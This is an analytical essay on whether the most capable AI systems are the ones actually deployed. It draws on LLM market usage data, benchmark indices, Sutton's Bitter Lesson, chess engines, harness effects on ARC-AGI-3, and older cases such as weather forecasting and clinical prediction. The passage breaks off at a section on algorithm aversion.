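# Whether capability advantage determines which AI systems are deployed

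## The claim, its two steps, and how deployment is measured

Many writers on the future of AI assume that the most capable systems will be the ones in use. This assumption usually rests on a two-step argument. The performance step is that systems that learn from data eventually outperform systems that people engineer by hand, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the Bitter Lesson in 2019. The adoption step is that companies, governments and individuals then adopt whichever system performs best.

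In an *engineered system*, the behaviour comes mainly from rules, features or models that people wrote. For example, a programmer might list suspicious phrases and have an email spam filter block any message that contains two of them. In a *learned system*, the behaviour comes mainly from training on data or experience. For a learned spam filter, the programmer supplies millions of messages that users have already marked as junk or not, and an algorithm adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its classifications match the users' labels. Learned systems still depend partly on engineers, who choose the training data and often add a few hand-written rules.

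*Capability* is how well a system performs a task. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If one spam filter catches 98 of 100 junk messages and another catches 90, and both let the same amount of real mail through, the first has a *capability advantage* of eight messages. *Deployment* is use for real work, inside or outside the company that built the system. An email provider deploys a filter when it runs the filter on its customers' mail or its own staff's. A filter that has never left the researcher's laptop has not been deployed, even if it scores highest on every benchmark.

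The two steps need different evidence. Most of the recent data on adoption comes from the market for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. This data can show whether buyers pick the strongest product, but it provides almost no evidence on whether learned systems outperform engineered ones, because practically every product in that market is a learned system.

### Three versions of the claim

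"The best system gets adopted" is loose enough to survive almost any evidence, so it helps to separate three readings of it.

In the strong version of the claim, capability alone decides, so buyers take the strongest system available, whatever it costs and whatever they used before. Steady, informed, large-scale use of a weaker system would count against this, provided that a stronger one was available for the same task. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined use on one large platform and found that about nine tenths of it in December 2025 ran on models that scored 0.6 or less on a general capability index, when the best model scored above 0.7. This does not by itself refute the strong version, because a general index cannot show whether the best model was better at the tasks people were using the weaker models for. For example, a restaurant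 that translates its menus with a modest model gives up nothing if the best model translates menus no better.

Under the conditional version of the claim, capability determines which system is deployed when costs are equal. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, describe something close to this as the prevailing view in the industry: price and performance should largely determine which model people choose, and other influences should fade. A buyer who picks a system that is both less capable and more expensive would be evidence against it. Nagle and Yue looked for such cases in the summer of 2025. Qwen 235B, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (0.75 against 0.67) and on a coding test (0.52 against 0.46), at about a tenth of the price. GPT-4.1, a closed model available only through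 OpenAI and its partners, was still used far more.

The conditional version can be tested only if "cost" means something an outsider can measure before seeing what the buyer chose. The listed price is only part of the cost, since moving to a new supplier takes engineering time and perhaps a legal review, and some buyers distrust foreign models. But if every puzzling choice counts as proof of a hidden cost, no choice could contradict the claim.

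In the weak version, capability is one of several factors that influence which systems are deployed, along with price, habit, speed and trust. This is almost certainly true, since anyone refuting it would have to show that large gains in capability leave use unchanged when everything else stays the same, which is unlikely. But it is not very informative without an estimate of how much capability matters, and that may depend on how far apart the rival systems are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between the top models and concludes that competitive pressure is shifting toward cost, reliability and real-world usefulness. When systems are nearly equal, price would settle most purchases even if every buyer cared mainly about quality. Data from such a period therefore reveal little about what buyers would do if one system became far more capable than the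 others.

Which version is true matters for safety. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that makes its model slightly slower and worse at its job, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. If the strong version is true, customers leave for a rival without the safeguard, and the developer must remove it or lose the market. Competition would remove any safety property that lowers performance, however small the loss and whatever the developer's intentions. If the conditional version is true, the developer can keep the safeguard by charging less, as long as it can afford the discount. If only the weak version is true, customers' habits might outweigh a small loss of performance, or a reputation for safety might attract customers. So the argument that competition will remove every safeguard that lowers performance requires the strong version, or the conditional version in a market where margins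 are too thin for discounts.

### Token share, spending share and user count

All of this presupposes that we know which systems people use, which can be measured in several ways. Providers bill for language models by the *token*, a short piece of text; a million tokens come to about 750,000 English words. A model's *token share* is its fraction of all the tokens a platform processes, and its *spending share* is its fraction of all the money customers spend there. Its *user count* is the number of customers who use it at all.

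A different model can lead on each of these measures. Suppose developers buy 80 million tokens of model A at $1 per million and 20 million tokens of model B at $15 per million. Model A has 80% of the tokens but 21% of the spending, $80 against model B's $300. Suppose also that A and B each have a few dozen corporate customers, while 200 hobbyists buy a total of 2 million tokens of model C at $1 per million. Model C then has the most users, though it barely changes A's and B's shares of tokens and spending.

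Real platforms show the same divergence. The web hosting company Vercel runs AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from its customers' software to models from many developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the American developer Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending but 30% of tokens. The model with the most tokens was V4 Flash, a very cheap one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Counting users produces a different ranking. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* rank models by "reach", the share of customer teams that use a model at all, and by "preference", the share of teams for which it is the main model by tokens. Between mid-August and mid-November 2026, a model listed as Jev led both rankings, with 19.0% for reach and 12.2% for preference, and no DeepSeek model was in the top ten for reach. The periods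 differ, so the comparison is rough, but a few teams with very large workloads can put a model at the top of a token ranking.

People can therefore accurately cite spending as evidence that quality determines which models buyers choose, or token counts as evidence that price does. Spending better reflects how much buyers value a model and which developers will have money for the next one, while token counts better reflect the amount of computation. Neither measures how many tasks were completed. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, which providers bill as tokens, and software agents (programs in which a model works through a job over many steps) send very long requests. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot built for agent work, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor on Vercel's gateway, so its token share would have risen steeply even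 if the number of requests had stayed the same.

Counting requests avoids that problem but gives a one-line question the same weight as an hour of automated programming. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives both measures for one platform in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026. Chinese developers had about 48% of requests, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Chinese models held the top five places by volume of data processed.

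Spending shares in the platform data are estimates. Vercel values every request at the developer's published list price, while Nagle and Yue multiplied tokens by the lowest price that any host charged for the model. Both methods count a large customer with a negotiated discount at the public rate, so they overstate the spending shares of the developers that discount most.

### What each data source covers

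Most of the published research relies on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models. It is useful because it lists open-weight and closed models from nearly every developer, and anyone can see their prices and token counts. But it handles a small and unusual slice of the market. Nagle and Yue put it at just under 1% of all paid use of language models through software connections, with estimates from 0.3% to 1.06% depending on whether they compared it with Google's published token volumes, OpenAI's estimated revenue or a survey of corporate buyers. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps. Demirer and colleagues found that programming made up nearly half of recent tokens, with role-play and technology at roughly 15% each, and they warn against treating this mix as typical of the economy.

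OpenRouter's data leave out chatbot subscriptions, models that people run on their own machines, and large companies' direct contracts with developers. Counting local use would raise the open-weight total, and counting direct contracts would raise the closed one. Nagle and Yue think that, on balance, OpenRouter overstates open-weight use, because its customers have sought out a service that makes switching easy. The direction seems right to me, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

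The 1% figure also dates from 2025. OpenRouter processed a little over 100 trillion tokens that year, but 210 trillion in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

Weekly headlines based on OpenRouter data need particular care because they count only the models on its top-nine list. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong news service, put Chinese models at 165.94 trillion tokens and American ones at 13.94 trillion, a ratio of 11.9 to 1. The platform's total that week was 252 trillion, so about 72 trillion tokens went to models outside the list. If all of those models were American, the ratio would be about 1.9 to 1. The true ratio lies somewhere between the two, and China leads either way.

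Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has the best records of individual firms. Demirer and colleagues obtained daily figures for each firm from July 2023 to June 2025, covering a customer base that probably includes more established companies than OpenRouter's. Researchers can use these records to follow one firm over time and see whether it uses several models at once, which OpenRouter's totals cannot show. But OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in those years, so the records show a lot about how firms move between one developer's models and very little about how they choose between developers. The records also end before the cheap models of 2026 arrived.

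Vercel's gateway covers live applications and is more current. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards*, the company publishes only percentages and ranks, without absolute volumes or customer names, so an outsider cannot tell whether a falling share means shrinking use or slower growth. The "open-weight" category in its monthly reports counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leaves out open-weight models from anyone else. Vercel also sells the service whose traffic it describes. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and switching on OpenRouter is nearly as easy. Both platforms therefore show how buyers behave when switching is easy, and a firm with a three-year contract may behave quite differently.

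Surveys of corporate buyers cover the direct contracts that the platforms miss, but their results conflict. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 78% of the chief information officers who responded used OpenAI's models in production, and OpenAI had about 56% of their spending. Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, put Anthropic first with 40% of corporate spending and OpenAI at 27%, according to figures relayed by the blogger kcalhoon. Different samples, dates and definitions of spending could explain the gap. Both firms also invest in AI companies, including OpenRouter. Until the gap is explained, the surveys are more reliable evidence that large companies use several suppliers than of which supplier leads.

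### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

To compare capability with use, most research on this market relies on a capability score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The score combines a set of benchmarks into one number out of 100. Version 5.0.1, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

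Demirer and colleagues caution that a step from 20 to 21 on the index may represent a different improvement than a step from 60 to 61. This is because the index combines tests that are scored in different ways. One test, AA-Briefcase, sets models multi-week office projects and rates them by Elo, the chess rating system based on wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A model that improves on nothing else therefore needs about 133 more Elo points to gain one index point, which under the standard Elo formula means beating its earlier version in roughly two out of three comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line jobs with a weight of 10%, gaining one index point takes ten percentage points, or about seven more jobs. A buyer might care about only one of these improvements.

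The value of a one-point gain also depends on the buyer's threshold. If a company can automate its invoices only when the model gets every line right, gains that fall short of that are worth nothing to the company, and the gain that reaches it may be worth the whole contract.

An average also hides differences between a model's scores on different kinds of work. In Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A buyer who went by the total would underrate the model for office work and overrate it for science.

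Finally, the index's scale changes between versions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced some of the older tests in version 4.0 because leading models had come close to the ceiling on them, and that the top score became 51. The top score had been above 70 under the version that Demirer and colleagues used, though no model had got worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) then shifted the weights toward agent work in June 2026, and version 5 changed them again, raising coding from 20% of the total to 25%. That change raised the scores of models that are good at coding even though they had not improved, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same version.

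## Why learned systems overtake engineered ones

The performance step of the argument comes largely from one short essay, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing amounts of computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

His reasoning starts from the falling price of computation. A researcher with a two-year project can treat the available computing power as roughly fixed. Under that limit, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can turn extra computation into better results improves every year, even without new ideas about the task. Eventually it passes the system with the built-in knowledge.

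Sutton names two methods that keep improving in this way, search and learning from data or experience. In search, a program works through possible courses of action, such as moves and replies in chess. Only learning produces a learned system as defined earlier, so Sutton's lesson is broader than the claim that learned systems beat engineered ones.

He also thinks built-in knowledge can slow later progress, because writing rules takes time away from general methods, researchers become attached to the approach they have worked on, and the rules complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He advises building systems that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

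### Sutton's four cases

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with special hardware and very deep search. Most computer chess researchers had been working on programs that used a human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in the victory, so it is an example of computation beating human knowledge rather than a learned system beating an engineered one.

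Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had tried to avoid search by exploiting expert knowledge of the game, but the approach that worked was large-scale search combined with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results to judge who is winning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, adds that Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful hand-written rules of thumb for it. The engineered competition was therefore weak. Go shows how well learning can do where experts cannot write down what they know, but it is less informative about other fields.

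In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that find the sequence of sounds most likely to have produced a recording. The statistical entries won. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later replaced these models, using even less human knowledge and even more computation.

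Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, or used SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing distinctive points in an image. Neural networks have replaced all of these, and engineers now build in much less than they used to. The networks Sutton describes still retain some human ideas about images, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture because moving an object doesn't change what it is.

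Sutton picked these cases to illustrate a pattern and did not count the fields in which built-in knowledge has kept its lead. The essay is therefore good evidence that such reversals happen but poor evidence of how often they do.

### A worked crossover

A learned system that starts behind an engineered one can overtake it by improving faster. Suppose an engineered system scores 60 on a test with no upper limit and gains 1 point a year as its developers add rules. A learned system scores 30 and gains 8 points each time its computation doubles, which happens once a year. After *t* years the scores are 60 + *t* and 30 + 8*t*, which are equal after about 4.3 years. Both systems then score about 64, and the learned system uses roughly 20 times its original computation.

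A team that has to show results in two years would be right to choose the engineered system, which would lead 62 to 46 at that point. The crossover date also depends heavily on how fast computation grows. If it doubles only every two years, the learned system gains 4 points a year and the crossover takes ten years. A rich laboratory could close the 30-point gap today by using 13 times the computation, since 30 points is 3.75 doublings.

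Two variations test other parts of the argument. In the first, the learned system's developers write rules by hand that immediately add 5 points to its score but cut the gain from each doubling to 6 points. In the second, the gain per doubling halves each time, from 8 points to 4, then 2, and so on.

| Year | Engineered | Learned | Learned, with added rules | Learned, with shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
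| 0 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 2 | 62 | 46 | 47 | 42 |
| 4 | 64 | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| 5 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 95 | 46 |

The added rules help the learned system for two and a half years and then hold it back, so it catches the engineered system only in year five. This is a numerical example of Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge, but it depends on the assumption that the rules reduce later gains. If the rules added 5 points without reducing later gains, the learned system would catch up sooner.

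The last column is more damaging to the general claim. If gains shrink that quickly, the learned system never gets above 46, however cheap computation becomes. Cheaper computation is therefore not enough unless the method also keeps turning it into better performance at a worthwhile rate, and only testing can show whether it does.

### Nielsen's objections

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen accepts much of the essay but disputes its account of Deep Blue, which he calls a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. At its peak, the machine examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features. Many of these came from expert chess knowledge, and some came from studying games that its predecessors had lost. One feature applied to a rook behind its own pawn when that pawn could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon move out of the way. The rook then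 got about half the credit of a rook on an open file. Deep Blue's developers said this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

Sutton could answer that the rival programs also contained chess knowledge, and that Deep Blue stood out because it searched more. That may be right, but the match can't show it, because Kasparov played only against search and chess knowledge combined.

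Nielsen's second objection is that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis sets no date. It could mean five years or a hundred, and someone choosing a method for the next decade needs to know which. He guesses that a program built like DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

He also anticipates Sutton's likely reply that hybrids may often win in the short run but more general systems eventually displace them. He answers that people use computers for much more than Sutton's examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system. Better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster chips have. He argues that excluding such tasks as "not AI" would amount to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods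 do badly.

The calculator is a weak counterexample to Sutton's research advice, since people already know an exact procedure for multiplication and learning has nothing to add. But it does limit what anyone can infer about deployment, because businesses buy plenty of software for tasks with known procedures. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, thinks Sutton's lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express mathematically. He points to protein folding and some areas of physics, where rapid progress came from combining machine learning with known symmetries.

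### Chess engines after Deep Blue

Chess is the best place to test these objections because engines play each other constantly and the results are public. In 2016 the champion engine was Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. It looked ahead through millions of positions, using alpha-beta search to discard lines of play that could not affect its choice of move. It scored the positions it reached with a formula, written by people, that added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure, piece mobility and king safety.

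*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, the program searches through many simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. This search usually ranks the moves better than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's ranking and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then plays more games against itself.

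After four hours of training on thousands of Google's AI chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64% of the points, or a lead of about 100 Elo. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it was choosing far better which ones to examine. The same algorithm beat the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), winning 90 games, losing 8 and drawing 2.

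The 100 Elo lead in the chess match might have been smaller under other conditions. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is little for its search speed, and the fixed time of one minute per move kept it from spending longer on difficult positions. The two programs also ran on very different hardware.

The engineered engine, Stockfish, recovered from its loss to AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, an open project, reproduced AlphaZero's approach, and the two kinds of engine competed for first place. In July 2020, more than two and a half years after the AlphaZero match, the blog Chess for All Ages (2020) reported that Stockfish 11, which still used the handwritten formula, had recently beaten Leela in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

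Stockfish's developers then replaced the formula with NNUE, a small neural network first used in shogi, and kept the search. A chess move changes only a little of the board, so the program recalculates only part of the network after each move, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a test of 60,000 fast games, in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo. The new version was stronger even though it searched at half the speed of the old one, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, because it judged each position better.

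The full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The handwritten formula remained in the program for another three years while the network kept improving. When the developers deleted the formula in August 2023, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess. At that gap, the weaker side would expect to score about a fifth of the points.

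This supports Sutton on the part of the program that judges positions. A network that learned from examples came to judge them better than rules based on decades of human chess knowledge, and the gap widened over time. But people still design much of the rest. The Stockfish team added inputs to version 18 that encode which pieces are under threat. For version 19, released in 2026, it removed some of those inputs as redundant and added others describing pairs of pawns, and it reports a gain of up to 44 Elo for the release as a whole. It also used a strong Leela network to re-score the hundreds of billions of positions on which Stockfish's network trains. The leading engine is still a hybrid, as Nielsen would expect, although the human contribution has moved from judging positions to choosing the network's inputs and designing the search.

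Stockfish is the chess engine that most players use. It is free and runs on an ordinary computer, and Lichess runs it in visitors' browsers. Companies such as Chessify sell access to faster hardware for it. AlphaZero was arguably the strongest chess engine in the world in December 2017, but it had no outside users because DeepMind never released it.

Stockfish is both the strongest engine and free, so its popularity cannot show whether players care more about strength or price. Extra strength probably matters little to most of them by now, since Stockfish beats every human even on old hardware, and a club player who wants to know where a game went wrong would hardly notice another 44 Elo.

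### Tables of data

Much commercial prediction uses tables, such as a bank's loan records with a row for each customer and columns for income, age and past defaults. The leading methods have long been based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The most successful version, gradient boosting, adds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Boosted trees learn from data just as neural networks do, so comparing the two tests Sutton's preference for general methods that use a lot of computation, but not whether learning beats hand-written rules.

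*Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets with around 10,000 training rows. Trees performed better even after extensive tuning of both, and they were faster. When the researchers rotated the data, which replaces each column with a mixture of several columns, neural networks came out ahead. Trees seem to benefit from assuming that each column means something by itself, which suits most tables. Income and age, for example, are separate facts about a person, and a method that treats them separately needs less data to use them well.

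The gap between neural networks and boosted trees looked less important in a wider comparison of 19 methods on 176 datasets (McElfresh et al., 2023, *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*). On many of the datasets, the difference in performance was negligible, or light tuning of the trees mattered more than the choice between trees and networks.

Neural networks have since gained ground by training on data other than the table they are asked to make predictions about. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. It reads a new table and makes its predictions in a single step, without separate training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four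 hours. This is close to what Sutton would predict, since the developers used a great deal of computation in advance to teach the network how to learn from tables.

*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark for tabular data, found pretrained networks like TabPFN strongest on smaller datasets. Boosted trees remained strong contenders overall, and conventional neural networks caught up with them when researchers trained the networks for longer and combined several into one predictor. A company with a small table, one with millions of rows and one that must retrain every hour could each sensibly choose a different method.

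### What engineering adds around a learned model

Engineering also matters after training. A language model in use runs inside a *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model that completes a level in twice as many moves as the human reference player gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

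In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on a set of unpublished games from its benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the best score was 99.9%. When both harnesses used the maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the low setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

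OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old play instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

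A better model also made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a fair comparison runs both models in the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Changing the model added about 55 points, and changing the harness added another 36 or 37.

Whether this counts against Sutton depends on what the engineers built into the harness. The OpenAI features contain no knowledge of the games. They let the model use what it has already worked out, and customers can turn them on for any task. Other harnesses contain strategies for the benchmark itself, which are closer to the built-in knowledge he warned about. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes one that researchers wrote with only a few of the public games in mind. On a variant of one game, this harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from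 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, draws a similar line. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that all customers can use. The distinction is harder to apply to the system NVIDIA (2026) built around Claude Opus 5, which uses a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had already used the same agent to speed up code for its chips, which suggests that the design is general. NVIDIA's headline comparison of 30% to 100% is much less informative, because the 100% comes from the public games, which are easier and open to inspection, and the 30% comes from the unpublished ones.

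The advantage of a good harness may not last. The benchmark's creators expect the most general ideas to move into the models. They cite step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to do and OpenAI later trained into its model o1. If that is the usual course, engineering around a model gives an early lead that lasts only until later models can do the same thing unaided, much as Sutton describes. Engineers would then move on to whatever the newest model still does badly.

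Astra also did some of the engineering itself. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements. With the standard harness, it kept notes in its own compact symbolic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindicating his long campaign for AI systems that use explicit symbolic models of the world. He has a point that symbols are useful, but here a trained model devised them rather than a programmer, which is close to Sutton's hope for systems that make their own discoveries.

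What matters to a buyer is the capability of the whole system. Two companies that pay for the same model can get very different results, partly because of settings that either could change in an afternoon.

### Performance and adoption

Sutton was advising researchers on which methods to pursue, and neither his advice nor his evidence about performance covers price. In the invented example, the learned system needed 20 times its original computation to match the engineered one. If computation had become 20 times cheaper, the cost stayed the same. If the developer bought more at the same price, the cost rose twentyfold, and customers who have to cover it might reasonably stay with the engineered system.

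In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, greater scale raises a system's average quality but leaves its errors unevenly spread, so it can handle one request well and fail on another that looks almost identical. Benchmark averages hide such failures from buyers. A February 2026 article on the economics site Econlib, which discusses the model alongside Sutton's essay, gives the example of a legal assistant who relies on a system that does brilliantly on 95% of contract reviews and who is then caught off guard by its confident mistake on a routine clause. A law firm liable for such mistakes could sensibly keep an older, rule-based checker that catches fewer problems overall, as long as its staff know which problems the checker misses.

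## How fast better learned systems replaced what came before

Other organizations besides law firms keep weaker systems that they understand. After a learned method has outperformed the existing one, the older method has remained in use for anywhere from one day to more than half a century, and the size of the performance gap explains little of this variation. The better methods include neural networks and simple statistical formulas, and the methods they outperformed include human judgment, equations from physics and earlier learned systems.

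### Machine translation and weather forecasting

In September 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced a neural network to succeed phrase-based translation, the method Google Translate had used since its launch ten years earlier. Both methods learned from data. The phrase-based method collected likely renderings of short phrases from translated documents and pieced them together, so it often lost track of how the parts of a long sentence were connected. The neural network takes in the whole sentence before it produces the first word.

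Google asked people who spoke both languages to score translations by its old system, its neural network and human translators from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the neural network 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The network therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) calls this share the "error reduction" and also reports an average of 60% across languages. The test sentences were simple and isolated, so the result is weaker evidence about long documents.

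Google Research reported that the Translate website and phone apps were already using the network for every Chinese-to-English translation on the day it was announced. Campus Technology's *Google Translate Update Reduces Errors Up to 85 Percent* (2016) put this at roughly 18 million translations a day. Users had not chosen the new system. Google could switch quickly because it ran both systems and could measure the gain by paying raters. A clumsy translation of a web page also rarely does much harm, and users typed into the same box as before.

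The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, also controlled both its old and new forecasting systems. The old system divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how conditions change. The learned system, AIFS, is a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours.

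ECMWF (2025) put AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025. It reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

ECMWF kept its physics model in use alongside AIFS, although AIFS is better on many measures and far cheaper to run, and upgraded both on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new AIFS beat the physics model on waves several days ahead and on snow cover, while the physics model gained a better treatment of sudden local downpours and sea ice. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining the two approaches and rules out replacing physical modelling. The roadmap ECMWF showed to users in 2026 schedules another major scientific update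 of the physics model alongside the centre's next supercomputer.

One reason is that the learned system depends on the physics system. A forecast must start from a complete picture of the atmosphere, but weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. The physics system fills these by combining the observations with its own recent forecast. According to ECMWF's technical notes, the learned ensemble starts from this picture and uses no observations in training. Without the physics system, AIFS would need another source for its starting point.

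The learned system also has some physics built in. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes layers that keep the network's outputs within physically consistent limits, and reports that they improved rain forecasts substantially. Stockfish's developers similarly gave their chess network human-designed inputs.

### Clinical judgment against statistical prediction

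Psychologists have had a better method available for much longer. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgment with formulas for predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas combined the same kind of information using fixed weights, usually estimated from past cases, and did at least as well as the professionals in nearly every study.

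Later reviews confirmed this with many more studies. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that the formula was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%.

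According to Kuncel (2013), people collect information well but are worse than an equation at combining it into one decision, and using an equation matters more than which one is used. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same test score the same weight, while a psychologist might give it more weight in the morning than in the afternoon.

Fifty-five years after Meehl's book, most clinicians still relied on judgment. In *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), 98% of the American clinical psychologists who responded used clinical judgment to make predictions and 31% used mechanical methods. Only 183 of the 491 people surveyed replied. In *Clinicians’ Practices and Attitudes Toward Depression Assessment*, a more recent survey of 585 clinicians in several countries, 80% mainly used clinical methods to combine information about depression and 11%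 mainly used statistical ones. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower percentages in the second don't show a decline.

The psychologists most often rejected mechanical prediction because they thought it was conceptually misguided, an objection that better accuracy cannot easily answer. Its advantage also looked less impressive to clinicians, because it tied with clinical judgment in about half the studies and clinicians in ordinary practice don't compare the two methods on their own patients. Clinicians were also the ones deciding whether to adopt a formula that would replace their own judgment.

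### Experiments on algorithm aversion

*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* calls this underuse *algorithm aversion*, a term from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Those experiments tested the narrower question of how people react after watching an algorithm make mistakes.

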